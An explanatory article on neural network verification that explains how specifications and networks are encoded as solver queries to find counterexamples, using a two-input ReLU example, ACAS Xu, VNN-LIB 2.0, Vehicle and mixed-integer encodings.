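# Finding counterexamples in neural networks: why solvers need both the specification and the model in a formal language

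## What a neural network verifier is asked to decide

A neural network verifier is a program that takes a trained network and a specification, which states precisely which outputs are acceptable for which inputs. The verifier tries either to prove that the network meets the specification on every input it covers, or to find a counterexample, which is one of those inputs for which the network gives an unacceptable output.

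The best-known test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied 45 networks from an early prototype of the system. Each network takes readings such as the speed and course of two aircraft, and outputs either a recommended turn or a clear-of-conflict result. Because the readings are real numbers, the set of possible inputs is effectively infinite (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019, *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*). A network that does well in millions of simulated encounters can still fail on an input that wasn't tested.

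### The network as a function

Once training is over, a network is on paper a fixed function: numbers go in and other numbers come out. Its nodes sit in layers. Each node multiplies the values from the layer before by constants (the weights), adds up the results together with one more constant (the bias), and passes the total through a simple activation function. In the notation of Liu and colleagues, layer i computes

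z_i = σ(W_i z_{i−1} + b_i)

where z_{i−1} is the list of values from the previous layer, W_i the table of weights, b_i the list of biases and σ the activation function. Training sets the weights and biases, and the verifier takes them as they are.

The most important activation function here is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z). It leaves positive values unchanged, in which case the node is active, and turns negative values into zero, in which case the node is inactive. A ReLU is therefore linear on each side of zero, with a kink at zero. These kinks are the main reason verification is hard. Without activation functions, the layers would reduce to one set of weighted sums, which standard methods for linear problems could handle easily. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, so up to 2^300 patterns of active and inactive nodes are possible.

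A much smaller network is enough to illustrate the problem. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1, then two ReLU nodes and one output:

h1 = max(0, x1 − x2)
h2 = max(0, x2 − x1)
y = h1 + h2

The input (0.7, 0.2) gives h1 = 0.5, h2 = 0 and y = 0.5. The differences x1 − x2 and x2 − x1 cannot both be positive, so at most one of h1 and h2 is active for any input, and y equals the distance between x1 and x2. Its largest value is 1, at the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1). A person can see this quickly in a network this small, but not in one with thousands of nodes, where a verifier has to work out how the output behaves from the weights.

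### Specifications

A specification has an input condition and an output condition, and it holds if every input that meets the first produces an output that meets the second. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, calls these the precondition and the postcondition, and gives an example from ACAS Xu. The precondition is that the other aircraft is at least 55,947 feet away with a speed of at most 60, while one's own aircraft has a speed of at least 1,145. The postcondition is that the network's score for doing nothing stays below 1,500. The network recommends the action with the lowest score, so the specification roughly means that the network should not overreact to a distant aircraft.

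For the small network, the input condition is that x1 and x2 both lie between 0 and 1. Two specifications share it:

- Specification A: y ≤ 0.8 for every such input. This is false, because (1, 0) gives y = 1.
- Specification B: y ≤ 1.2 for every such input. This is true, because y never exceeds 1.

Specifications of this sort rarely describe the whole task. Nobody can define mathematically what it is to recognise a cat, which is why people train networks to do it. But one can often specify a partial property that any decent cat recogniser should have. A network can meet that specification and still be useless or dangerous in ways it does not cover. Albarghouthi even argues that specification is harder than verification.

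The most widely studied partial property is local robustness: small changes to a given input should not change the predicted class. Suppose a classifier f gives each class j a score f_j(x) and predicts the class with the highest score. Let x0 be the given input, say a photograph, c its correct class, and ε the largest change to be tolerated. Local robustness at x0 is then the specification

for every x with ‖x − x0‖ ≤ ε: f_c(x) > f_j(x) for every class j other than c.

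The double bars stand for a measure of distance. A common choice is the largest change to any single coordinate, so ε = 0.1 lets every pixel change by up to 0.1 at the same time. The property is "local" because the formula covers only the neighbourhood of one photograph.

The term "robustness" is also used for a second formula. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) defines robustness around x0 by requiring that the output vector move by no more than some small δ. A network can satisfy either formula while violating the other, because scores can shift by a lot without changing which is highest, and near a boundary between classes a tiny shift can change it. Readers therefore need to know which formula the verifier received to interpret a claim that a network "is robust".

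### From "every input" to "some input"

Both specifications for the small network begin with "for every input", and there are infinitely many inputs to go through. Verifiers get around this with a step of elementary logic. Write P for the input condition and Q for the output condition. The specification is

for every x: if P(x), then Q(f(x)).

This is false exactly when the following is true:

there is some x such that P(x) and not Q(f(x)).

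A counterexample is an input x that violates the specification. A verifier can decide whether the specification holds by searching for a counterexample. If one exists, the specification is refuted, and x shows where it fails. If none exists, the specification holds for every input, including those nobody has tried. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) describe this search as what verifiers do in practice.

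The combined question is a query. It is satisfiable if a counterexample exists and unsatisfiable if none does. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, which sets out a common language for such queries, define the terms a little more exactly: a query is satisfiable if some choice of input values makes all of its conditions true at once. For the small network, the query for specification A collects these conditions:

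0 ≤ x1 ≤ 1, 0 ≤ x2 ≤ 1, h1 = max(0, x1 − x2), h2 = max(0, x2 − x1), y = h1 + h2, y > 0.8

The last condition is the negation of what the specification requires. The values x1 = 1, x2 = 0, h1 = 1, h2 = 0, y = 1 meet all six conditions, so the query is satisfiable and specification A fails. The query for specification B is the same except that it ends in y > 1.2. At most one of h1 and h2 can be above zero, and neither can be above 1, so no values meet all of its conditions. The query is therefore unsatisfiable, and specification B is proved.

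"Unsatisfiable" is the good result, because it means that no counterexample exists, but it is easy to make a mistake when writing the query. VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition, treats each specification file as a definition of the counterexamples, as *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* explains (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). Whoever writes the file therefore has to negate the specification by hand, which Cordeiro and colleagues list among the weaknesses of the format. For local robustness, the specification requires class c to beat the first rival and the second rival and so on. The query has to look for an input on which the first rival scores at least as high as c, or the second does, or the third. If the writer keeps the "and", the query asks for an input on which every rival scores at least as high as c. That query may well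 be unsatisfiable even if the network is not robust, so the result could be mistaken for a proof of robustness.

A counterexample is also easier for an outsider to check than an answer of "unsatisfiable". As Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) point out in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, checking a counterexample only requires running the network. Here, that means feeding in (1, 0) and confirming that the output is 1. An answer of "unsatisfiable" comes with no such input, so an outsider must either trust the verifier or ask for a proof that a separate program can check, and such proofs can be very large.

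### Sound and complete

In practice, a verifier may also report "unknown" or run out of time.

A verifier is sound if it never reports "no counterexample" when one exists. A sound verifier may fail to settle specification B, but it will never declare that specification A holds. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it settles every query it accepts, so it must eventually find a counterexample to A and establish that B has none. The two properties are independent. For example, a program that answered "unknown" to every query would be sound but not complete. Liu and colleagues also require that any violation a complete verifier reports be real. Some methods replace the network with an approximation that allows extra outputs, so a violation they find may not occur in the original network.

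SobolBox, Sarthak Das's entrant in the 2026 competition, gives up soundness. It runs the network on a spread of sample points, refines the most promising ones, and estimates the output range from the results, so the estimate can be narrower than the true range. If the estimated range contains no violation, SobolBox reports "unsatisfiable". Das describes these verdicts as high-confidence but unsound. On the small network, if the samples stayed away from the corners (1, 0) and (0, 1), SobolBox might estimate that y never exceeds 0.75 and wrongly pass specification A. This is unlikely with two inputs and a decent spread of points, but much harder to rule out with thousands of inputs.

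A verifier that is sound on paper can still have bugs, so the competition includes test sets built to catch them. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes one called SoundnessBench. Every query in it has a counterexample, and some are deliberately hard to find, so an "unsatisfiable" verdict very likely means the verifier has a fault. Another set consists of small ReLU networks translated from 100 logic formulas, half known to be satisfiable and half known to be unsatisfiable. Tools gain 10 points for a correct result and lose 150 for an incorrect one. Even so, Ladner and colleagues list eight of the thirteen tools in 2026 with at least one result that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. Agate, an early-stage tool, had 955 such results, and its developer traced invalid counterexamples to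 a last-minute bug in the code that writes them out.

The main drawback of completeness is running time, which in the worst case grows exponentially with the size of the network. For one of the 2026 test sets, Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN, the tool that went on to win, on 60,000 local-robustness queries with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. It left 2,994 of them undecided, about 5% overall and over 14% on the hardest of the six networks.

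### Three views of the task

There are three broad views of how to go about answering a query.

One approach is to write the network and the negated specification as a single set of constraints, much like the six conditions above, and pass them to a solver, a program that decides whether a set of constraints has a solution. Katz and colleagues took this approach with Reluplex, which extended a standard algorithm for linear constraints to handle ReLUs directly. A solver of this kind can either find a counterexample or prove that none exists.

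Another approach is to search by running the network on inputs and using the outputs to choose better ones. For specification A, the program might start at (0.6, 0.3), detect that y rises as the two inputs move apart, and keep moving them apart until it reaches a corner. This method can find a counterexample but can never show that there is none. The survey by Liu and colleagues excludes such testing methods.

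In the remaining approach, the verifier first proves an upper bound on y that holds for the whole square of inputs, without solving for any particular input. A bound of 1.2 or lower proves specification B. A higher bound is inconclusive, so the verifier has to refine it or try something else.

Actual tools combine methods from these three views. NNV, from Vanderbilt University, first simulates a fixed number of inputs and computes guaranteed output ranges only if none of them is a counterexample. Agate runs an attack and a bounding method side by side. α,β-CROWN relies mainly on bounds and splits the query into cases when the bounds are too loose. For smaller networks, it also passes a full set of constraints to a mixed-integer solver, which handles linear constraints with some whole-number variables. The three views are therefore better understood as claims about which part of a tool contributes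 most to the answer than as categories of tools.

SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal baseline that Kaulen entered in 2026, searches for counterexamples by following the network's gradients, then makes one attempt at a proof using bounds. Ladner and colleagues report 1,007 satisfiable verdicts for SuperSimple and 1,182 for the winner, α,β-CROWN, although SuperSimple took part in only 17 of the benchmarks and α,β-CROWN in 24. The counts for unsatisfiable verdicts were 544 and 1,982. These results suggest that simple methods may be more competitive at finding counterexamples than at ruling them out.

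Any program that searches for counterexamples needs the specification in a form it can check, because otherwise it could not recognise a counterexample. It can search by running the network, without encoding the network as constraints, but this kind of search may be unlikely to find some counterexamples, however many inputs it tries. The three views disagree about whether finding a counterexample requires a formal encoding of the network as well as the specification, or whether being able to run the network is enough.

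## The case for translating both the specification and the network

A solver receives only a list of variables and a list of constraints, and it may give the variables any values that meet the constraints. Queries to the first solvers for ReLU networks therefore included everything that makes an input a counterexample. If a query leaves something out, the solver can return answers that aren't counterexamples.

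### What goes wrong when a part is missing

Take the query for specification A and leave out the three equations that describe the small network. What remains is

0 ≤ x1 ≤ 1, 0 ≤ x2 ≤ 1, y > 0.8

Without the network, nothing relates y to the inputs, so a solver could return x1 = 0.5, x2 = 0.5, y = 7, even though the network's real output on that input is 0. The network satisfies specification B, but the solver can again set y to 7 and report a violation.

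If the query instead keeps the equations but drops y > 0.8, every run of the network on the unit square is a solution, including (0.5, 0.5), whose output of 0 is harmless. Dropping only the input condition is a subtler mistake. The query for specification B then has the solution (3, 0), which gives y = 3, although B covers only inputs in the square.

So the query has to join the input condition, the network and the negated output condition with "and". The early definitions have this form. In *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, Ehlers (2017) defines the task for a network that computes a function f as finding values that meet a set of linear constraints on its inputs and outputs and for which f(x) = y, or concluding that there are none. Katz and colleagues likewise call a property satisfiable on a network only if some x and y meet the property and y is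 the network's output for x. Both definitions rule out answers like y = 7 by requiring y to come from the network.

Ehlers gives a practical reason for supplying the specification and the network together. Before the main search, Ehlers's method computes upper and lower limits for the value of every node. Because it includes the specification among the constraints, these limits can be tighter than those computed from the network alone.

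The small network shows how an output condition can narrow the inputs. Suppose the solver is looking for a counterexample to specification A and considers the case where h1 is inactive. Then y = h2, so y > 0.8 requires x2 − x1 > 0.8. Since both inputs lie between 0 and 1, x2 must be above 0.8 and x1 below 0.2, which limits the search to one corner of the square before the solver tries any inputs.

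This argument concerns solvers and does not show that a program that computes y by running the network needs an encoding of it. Ladner and colleagues report that SobolBox, for example, treats the network as a black box but uses Z3, a general-purpose solver, to read the input bounds from the specification file and to check SobolBox's estimate of the network's output range against the specification. Z3 therefore works with the specification and, in place of the network, an estimate of its outputs.

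### Turning a specification into constraints

The input condition is usually easy to translate. If each input has a lower and an upper limit, the condition is a box, and each input contributes two inequalities, so the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network need ten. For local robustness with ε = 0.1, a pixel with value 0.4 gets the limits 0.3 and 0.5. A pixel with value 0.95 gets 0.85 and 1, if the specification also limits pixels to the valid maximum of 1. These limits form a box because distance is measured as the largest change to any single coordinate. Straight-line distance would involve squares, which linear constraints can't express.

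The output condition for robustness is a little harder, because its negation contains an "or". If class 0 is the correct one out of three, a counterexample satisfies

y1 ≥ y0 or y2 ≥ y0

Many verifiers don't accept an "or", according to the manual for Vehicle, a higher-level specification language. Users can instead write a separate query for each rival class. The network is robust around the image if every query is unsatisfiable, and a single satisfiable query refutes robustness. One image benchmark in the 2026 competition has 200 classes, so this method would require 199 queries per image.

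Ehlers suggests instead adding an output node to the network whose value is at or above zero exactly when the combined condition holds. Here the node could compute the larger of y1 − y0 and y2 − y0. The solver then has only one inequality to satisfy, but the network now includes part of the specification.

In practice, most verifiers read specifications in VNN-LIB. In version 2.0, after an opening line with the version number, the query for specification A looks like this:

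```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))

(assert (>= X[0] 0.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 1.0))
(assert (>= X[1] 0.0))
(assert (<= X[1] 1.0))
(assert (> Y[0] 0.8))
```

Operators come before the values they apply to, and numbering starts at zero, so X[0] is x1 and X[1] is x2. The word "real" lets the verifier treat the network as a function on real numbers, although computers run networks with rounded numbers.

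The nodes h1 and h2 are missing from the VNN-LIB file. They are in a separate network file, usually in ONNX, the common format for trained networks, and the user links f to that file when starting the verifier. On its own, the VNN-LIB file is the defective query from above, with y free. Cordeiro and colleagues therefore treat the two files together as the statement of the problem.

Roy and colleagues explain that VNN-LIB deliberately keeps the specification and the network in separate files. Queries in SMT-LIB, the equivalent language for SMT solvers (which handle formulas that combine true-or-false logic with arithmetic), are self-contained. A self-contained VNN-LIB query would have to include a rewritten copy of the network, and the verifier would check that copy. With two files, the verifier can start from the model file that people deploy. A solver-based verifier still has to turn that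 model into constraints, but does so internally.

### Specifications about more than one run

Some specifications compare the network's outputs on different inputs. A common example is monotonicity, which requires that the output not go down when one input goes up and the others stay the same. Designers of database systems want this from networks that estimate how many records a search will return. No single input can violate monotonicity, so a counterexample has to be a pair of inputs.

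The standard technique is self-composition, which places two copies of the network side by side. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, describe it as duplicating the network's graph, so that the combined function takes the pair (x, x′) to the pair (f(x), f(x′)). The query can then compare the two inputs and the two outputs. For the small network, a query about monotonicity in x1 asks for values with

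x1 ≤ x1′, x2 = x2′, y > y′

together with the input limits and equations for both copies. The inputs (0, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) are a solution. Raising x1 from 0 to 0.5 lowers the output from 0.5 to 0, so the network is not monotonic in x1.

A single query can include two different networks in the same way. *Vehicle* (2022), an early paper on the specification language, describes a small "student" network trained to imitate a larger "teacher". The specification requires that their outputs differ by at most ε on every input. The query language of Marabou, an SMT-based verifier, couldn't express this at the time. The paper argues that Marabou's search engine could have handled the problem, because it represents a network only as variables and constraints, and a second network adds more of them. This is one of the better arguments for a full encoding, since the same search procedure can handle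 questions that its designers did not plan for.

Katz and colleagues used two copies of the network to check global robustness, which requires that any two sufficiently close inputs, anywhere in the input space, produce similar outputs. The second copy doubles the number of ReLUs, and the search is no longer confined to the neighbourhood of one point. They could prove global robustness only for small networks. *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (2023) cites later work that verified global robustness and fairness specifications. The paper suggests that real networks may not use their full combinatorial potential, which would leave fewer cases to search than the worst case implies.

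### VNN-LIB 1.0 and its replacement

In their May 2026 paper on VNN-LIB 2.0, Roy and colleagues list four faults in version 1.0: it had no formal syntax, no types and no formal semantics, and it could express too little.

Before version 2.0, VNN-LIB had no formal syntax, so developers wrote their own parsers, which accepted incompatible variants of the language. Version 2.0 has a formal grammar and comes with ready-made parsers. *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) reports that these run between 2 and 1,000 times faster than the parsers in some existing solvers.

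The limit on what users could express was more serious. Version 1.0 assumed one network with one input and one output, so it had no direct way to state monotonicity. Users got around this by merging several models into one ONNX file before verification. Roy and colleagues object that a verifier can't share the limits it works out for one copy with the other, and that the merged file is not what runs in deployment. In version 2.0, the monotonicity query can be written with two declarations:

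```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))

(declare-network g
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input V real [2])
  (declare-output W real [1]))

(assert (<= X[0] V[0]))
(assert (== X[1] V[1]))
(assert (> Y[0] W[0]))
```

The full query also needs the limits on the four input values. The "equal-to" line requires both names to refer to the same model file, so anything the verifier proves about one copy's nodes before using the conditions on a particular input also holds for the other copy. The "isomorphic-to" keyword covers networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a network before and after retraining. Users can also place conditions on values inside the network, which version 1.0 didn't allow.

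Version 1.0 also caused confusion because users had no way to specify which kind of numbers the verifier should use. Version 2.0 requires a type and a shape for every input and output, and a checker rejects queries that don't match them. For instance, it would reject X[2] in the query for specification A, because f has only two inputs, X[0] and X[1]. It also rejects queries that add a 16-bit number to a 32-bit one, even though this could be done safely.

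The last fault was the lack of a formal semantics, meaning a precise rule that assigns each query its mathematical question. Without such a rule, nobody could prove that a solver answers the right question or that a tool generates the right query. In version 2.0, a query consists of network declarations N and assertions A. Given a set of models M, the query is satisfiable exactly when

there is an X such that every assertion in A is true under Δ(N, M, X)

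Here X assigns values only to the declared inputs. Δ is the table of values obtained by applying the models to X, including all the outputs and any declared inner values. Because "there is" applies only to the inputs, a correct solver can't set y = 7 unless the models produce that value from X. The main argument for including the network is therefore built into the definition of the language.

Roy and colleagues also wrote the whole standard in Agda, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. This forces the syntax, type rules and semantics to be consistent with each other, and developers can build on it to prove properties of their own tools.

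The move to version 2.0 is well under way. According to Ladner and colleagues, every benchmark in the regular track of the 2026 competition included a 2.0 version of its specifications. Four benchmarks in the extended track came only in 2.0, including a set of monotonicity queries for ACAS Xu networks. Tools used the older files when they met a construct they didn't support. PyRAT, which mainly computes guaranteed output ranges, added support for several inputs and networks, so the language is also useful to tools that don't pass a full set of constraints to a solver.

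### Building the specification into the network

When a specification language is too weak, its users can move part of the specification into the network. LinearizeNN, a competition benchmark from Stony Brook University, does this for a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. The designers had approximated the controller with a set of simple linear formulas and wanted to check that the approximation was close enough. For each formula, the specification has the form

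Ax + b + L ≤ f(x) ≤ Ax + b + U

where Ax + b is the approximation and L and U set the permitted error. The limits on the output depend on the input, and the designers could not express this in VNN-LIB at the time. They therefore added a connection that copies the inputs directly to the output, followed by a layer that computes the linear formula. The specification could then refer to outputs alone.

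The same trick works on the small network. To check whether y ≤ x1 always holds, one can add an output d = y − x1 and check whether d can be above 0. The input (0, 1) gives d = 1, so the property does not always hold. The extra output is unnecessary in VNN-LIB 2.0, because the last assertion can compare Y[0] with X[0] directly.

A second benchmark, ml4acopf, needs much more than a copied input. Its networks predict how to run an electrical grid, and the specification limits how far a prediction may violate physical and engineering constraints, such as the balance of power at each point of the grid. Calculating these violations requires sines and cosines, which VNN-LIB lacks. The designers, from the Georgia Institute of Technology and Los Alamos National Laboratory, therefore attached to the network a second component that calculates the violations. The specification file then only has to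 limit the result.

This makes the file simple but the network harder to verify. The predictor uses only weighted sums and ReLUs, but the attached part adds squares, sigmoids and trigonometric functions. A verifier restricted to ReLUs could handle the predictor but not the combined network. VNN-LIB 2.0 doesn't remove the problem, because its grammar includes addition, subtraction and multiplication but no sine or cosine.

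Agate, the early-stage tool from the 2026 competition, applies this idea to every query by transforming the model and the specification into a single model that expresses whether the query is satisfiable. For specification A, such a model could take x1 and x2 and output y − 0.8, so that any input in the square with a positive output is a counterexample. *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (Bak, Liu and Johnson, 2021) describes DNNF, an earlier tool by Agate's developer, David Shriver, that used a similar transformation. DNNF turned a specification into a set of robustness problems, so that standard methods for attacking classifiers could look for counterexamples. It could handle direct relations between input and output, such as y > x, but it did not attempt to prove that a specification holds. Agate combines all the subproblems into one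 model and can also attempt a proof.

Agate complicates the case for solver constraints. It needs precise forms of both the specification and the network and combines them as a solver query does, but the result is another network instead of a set of constraints. An attack can run this network and try to increase its output, while a bounding method can try to prove that the output never exceeds zero. The case for combining the specification and the network is therefore stronger than the case for any particular format.

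### Compiling from a higher-level language

VNN-LIB files are hard to write and to check by eye. Cordeiro and colleagues describe a robustness specification, for a network with 792 inputs, that fits on one line as a formula but takes a couple of thousand lines in VNN-LIB 1.0. The numbers are also hard to interpret because designers usually rescale measurements before passing them to a network, so a limit of 3.25 metres might appear as 0.90625.

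Vehicle lets users write the specification in ordinary units and compiles it into solver queries. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2025), in *Vehicle*, illustrate this with a car on a straight road 6 metres wide. A crosswind pushes the car sideways, its position sensor can be off by up to 0.25 metres, and a small network corrects the steering. They want to prove that the car never leaves the road if the wind changes by at most 1 per unit of time. They first proved in Agda that this follows from a simpler property of the network. Let s be the current sensor reading in metres from the centre of the road, p the previous reading, and r the network's output. If s and p both lie between −3.25 and 3.25, the network must ensure that

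−1.25 < r + 2s − p < 1.25

The network doesn't receive s and p directly. The program around it rescales them from the range −4 to 4 to the range 0 to 1, so the actual inputs are u = (s + 4)/8 and v = (p + 4)/8. Vehicle has to restate the specification in terms of u, v and r. Since s = 8u − 4 and p = 8v − 4, the middle expression becomes r + 16u − 8v − 4, and the limits of ±3.25 become 0.09375 and 0.90625. A counterexample has to break one of the two inequalities, so Vehicle generates two queries. Both contain the limits on u and v, and they end with

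- 16u − 8v + r ≤ 2.75
- 16u − 8v + r ≥ 5.25

Vehicle sends both queries to Marabou. If both are unsatisfiable, the network has the required property. If either is satisfiable, Vehicle converts the counterexample back into the original units, so u = 0.25 becomes a reading of −2 metres. For more complicated specifications, it builds a tree of "and" and "or" steps with a query at the end of each branch, then combines the results to determine whether the network satisfies the original specification.

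Vehicle does not extend what the solver can do. Marabou accepts only linear constraints and questions of the form "is there an input such that...". If a user multiplies two unknowns, or writes a specification that alternates between "for every" and "there is", Vehicle rejects it and reports which part caused the problem, which is useful because some specifications run to more than 300 lines. CAISAR, another high-level language, works with many more verifiers than Vehicle, but according to Cordeiro and colleagues it lacks a type system like Vehicle's, which checks input and output sizes before verification.

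### When the translation is wrong

A solver's answer applies only to the constraints it was given. If those constraints don't match the intended specification, the solver can solve the query correctly and still give the wrong answer to the user's question.

Confusing > with ≥ in the query can be enough to give a misleading result. Suppose the specification for the small network is y ≤ 1, which is true. The query should ask for y > 1. If the writer puts y ≥ 1 instead, the solver will return (1, 0) as a counterexample. Running the network on that input reveals the mistake, because the output is exactly 1, which the specification allows. Now suppose the specification is y < 1, which is false. The query should ask for y ≥ 1. If the writer puts y > 1 instead, the solver will correctly answer "unsatisfiable". The false specification then appears to be proved, and there is no counterexample to check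 by running the network. Tools can introduce the same kind of error. Agate's developer submitted it to the competition when its parser could not yet handle strict inequalities.

For satisfiable answers, testing the counterexample against the original files can catch translation mistakes. In the 2026 competition, the organisers ran each submitted input through a reference program for ONNX models and compared the result with the original specification. This check doesn't depend on how a tool translated the problem, so it can also reveal mistakes in translating a solution back, but not mistakes in the specification file itself.

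For unsatisfiable answers, mistakes have to be prevented during translation. VNN-LIB 2.0's grammar and types catch some of them, but can't catch someone writing y > 1 instead of y ≥ 1, because both are well-formed. The writer also still has to negate the specification by hand. Vehicle negates it automatically, and Daggitt and colleagues proved in Agda that the queries it generates match the original specification. They have not proved the correctness of the part that exports results to Agda for use in larger proofs, and Vehicle still depends on Marabou's answers being correct. Even so, a proof about the compiler covers every specification it accepts, whereas a person writing queries by hand can make a new mistake in each one.

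The meaning of the network is less well defined than that of the specification. Roy and colleagues define the meaning of a VNN-LIB query in terms of the meaning of the ONNX model, but nobody has published a formal definition of ONNX. Cordeiro and colleagues found that its documentation describes convolution, one of the most common operations in image networks, in a single sentence with no formula. Roy and colleagues therefore specify what any definition of ONNX would have to provide and build VNN-LIB on top of that. This design lets VNN-LIB keep working when ONNX changes, but until the definition exists, two verifiers could follow the standard and still interpret the same network differently.

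A perfect translation doesn't help if the specification misstates what people want. Katz and colleagues checked 36 ACAS Xu networks against the requirement that, when the other aircraft is distant and much slower, clear-of-conflict should never be the worst-rated option. Reluplex found counterexamples for 35 of them, but these turned out to be acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, even when the other aircraft is far away. For another requirement, Reluplex found an input on which a network disagreed with the lookup table it was meant to replace, and the team planned to fix this by retraining.

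## How a network is written as constraints

A solver-based verifier has to turn the network into constraints before it can search for a counterexample. Most of this is easy because layers consist largely of weighted sums, which are already linear equations. Activation functions are harder, and how to write them depends on the type of solver.

### Layers as equations

Li and Li (2025), in *MUC-G4*, set out the usual translation for an SMT solver. Each hidden node gets two variables: z for the weighted sum that enters the ReLU, and h for the value that comes out. For the small network, the weighted sums give three equations:

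z1 = x1 − x2
z2 = x2 − x1
y = h1 + h2

The weights and biases are constants by this stage, so the equations are linear no matter how many layers the network has. An ACAS Xu network, with 5 inputs, 300 ReLUs and 5 outputs, needs 610 variables and 305 equations.

Several other kinds of layer work the same way. A convolution applies one small set of weights at every position in an image, so it is many weighted sums that share their weights. Batch normalisation rescales values using averages collected during training, which stay constant once training ends.

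So far, no constraint connects h1 to z1, so a solver could set h1 to 7 on any input, just as it could set y to 7 when the query left out the network.

### Two cases for an SMT solver

An SMT solver accepts "or", so the encoding can spell out the two cases of a ReLU:

(z ≥ 0 and h = z) or (z < 0 and h = 0)

The complete query for specification A is then

0 ≤ x1 ≤ 1, 0 ≤ x2 ≤ 1
z1 = x1 − x2, z2 = x2 − x1, y = h1 + h2
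(z1 ≥ 0 and h1 = z1) or (z1 < 0 and h1 = 0)
(z2 ≥ 0 and h2 = z2) or (z2 < 0 and h2 = 0)
y > 0.8

The values x1 = 1, x2 = 0, z1 = 1, z2 = −1, h1 = 1, h2 = 0 and y = 1 meet every condition. The solutions are exactly the runs of the network on the unit square with an output above 0.8.

Once the solver has picked a case for every ReLU, the "or"s disappear, leaving a linear program, a set of linear constraints that standard methods solve quickly. But the number of possible combinations doubles with every ReLU. *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2023) describes NeuralSAT, a tool that gives each ReLU a true-or-false variable so that one part of the tool can choose cases while another checks the arithmetic. According to the paper, general-purpose SMT solvers don't scale to the formulas that large networks produce, and even early specialised solvers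 such as Reluplex struggle with realistic ones.

Small changes to the encoding can save time. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) adds a variable g = h − z for each ReLU with input z and output h. Because a ReLU's output is never below its input, g is never negative. The solver sets z ≥ 0 and g ≤ 0 to choose the active case, or z ≤ 0 and h ≤ 0 to choose the inactive case. Either way, it only changes bounds on existing variables and adds no equation, which tends to make the search faster.

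### Four inequalities for a mixed-integer solver

The standard form of a mixed-integer problem has no "or". All of its linear constraints must hold together, but some variables may have to be whole numbers. The encoding therefore gives each ReLU a variable a that must be 0 or 1, where 1 means active and 0 means inactive. It also needs a lower bound l and an upper bound u on z. If l is below zero and u above it, four inequalities describe the ReLU:

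h ≥ 0
h ≥ z
h ≤ u·a
h ≤ z − l(1 − a)

If a = 1, the fourth inequality becomes h ≤ z. Together with h ≥ z, this forces h = z, and the first inequality then requires z to be at least 0. The third only requires h ≤ u, which holds anyway. If a = 0, the third inequality becomes h ≤ 0, so h = 0, and the second requires z to be at most 0. The fourth adds nothing, because z is never below l. The variable a therefore switches off whichever upper limit doesn't apply. This is a version of the big-M trick, a standard method that uses a constant M large enough to keep a constraint from having any effect.

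In the small network, both inputs lie between 0 and 1, so z1 and z2 lie between −1 and 1. With l = −1 and u = 1, the eight inequalities are

h1 ≥ 0, h1 ≥ x1 − x2, h1 ≤ a1, h1 ≤ x1 − x2 + 1 − a1
h2 ≥ 0, h2 ≥ x2 − x1, h2 ≤ a2, h2 ≤ x2 − x1 + 1 − a2

The query also contains the input limits and y = h1 + h2. There are four ways to set a1 and a2:

| a1 | a2 | What the constraints force | Largest y |
|---|---|---|---|
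| 0 | 0 | x1 = x2, h1 = 0, h2 = 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | x1 ≥ x2, h1 = x1 − x2, h2 = 0 | 1, at (1, 0) |
| 0 | 1 | x2 ≥ x1, h1 = 0, h2 = x2 − x1 | 1, at (0, 1) |
| 1 | 1 | x1 = x2, h1 = 0, h2 = 0 | 0 |

The query for specification A includes the constraint y > 0.8. The second and third rows both contain solutions, so the query is satisfiable and the specification fails. The query for specification B includes the constraint y > 1.2 instead. No row contains a solution, so the query is unsatisfiable and the specification holds.

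Mixed-integer solvers generally don't accept strict inequalities such as y > 0.8, but they can maximize a variable, so a verifier can use one to maximize y instead. The maximum is 1, which is enough to decide both specifications.

### Why the bounds matter

Any correct values of l and u lead to the same final answer, but tight ones can save the solver a great deal of work. A mixed-integer solver usually begins with a relaxation, a looser and easier set of constraints that admits every real behaviour of the network and some unreal ones. In this case, it lets a take any value from 0 to 1, including fractions. The last two inequalities then combine into one upper limit:

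h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

On a graph of h against z, this limit is the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u). Together with the constraints h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z, it encloses the bent line of the ReLU in a triangle.

For the small network, the limits are h1 ≤ (z1 + 1)/2 and h2 ≤ (z2 + 1)/2. Since z2 = −z1, adding them gives y ≤ 1. The relaxation therefore proves specification B before the solver tries any combination of a1 and a2.

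Specification A takes more work. The relaxation allows x1 = x2 = 0.5 with a1 = a2 = 0.5, h1 = h2 = 0.5 and y = 1, but the real network outputs 0 on that input. This is a false counterexample, a solution of the relaxed problem that the real network does not reproduce. If the solver finds it, the solver has to go on to try whole-number values of a1 and a2.

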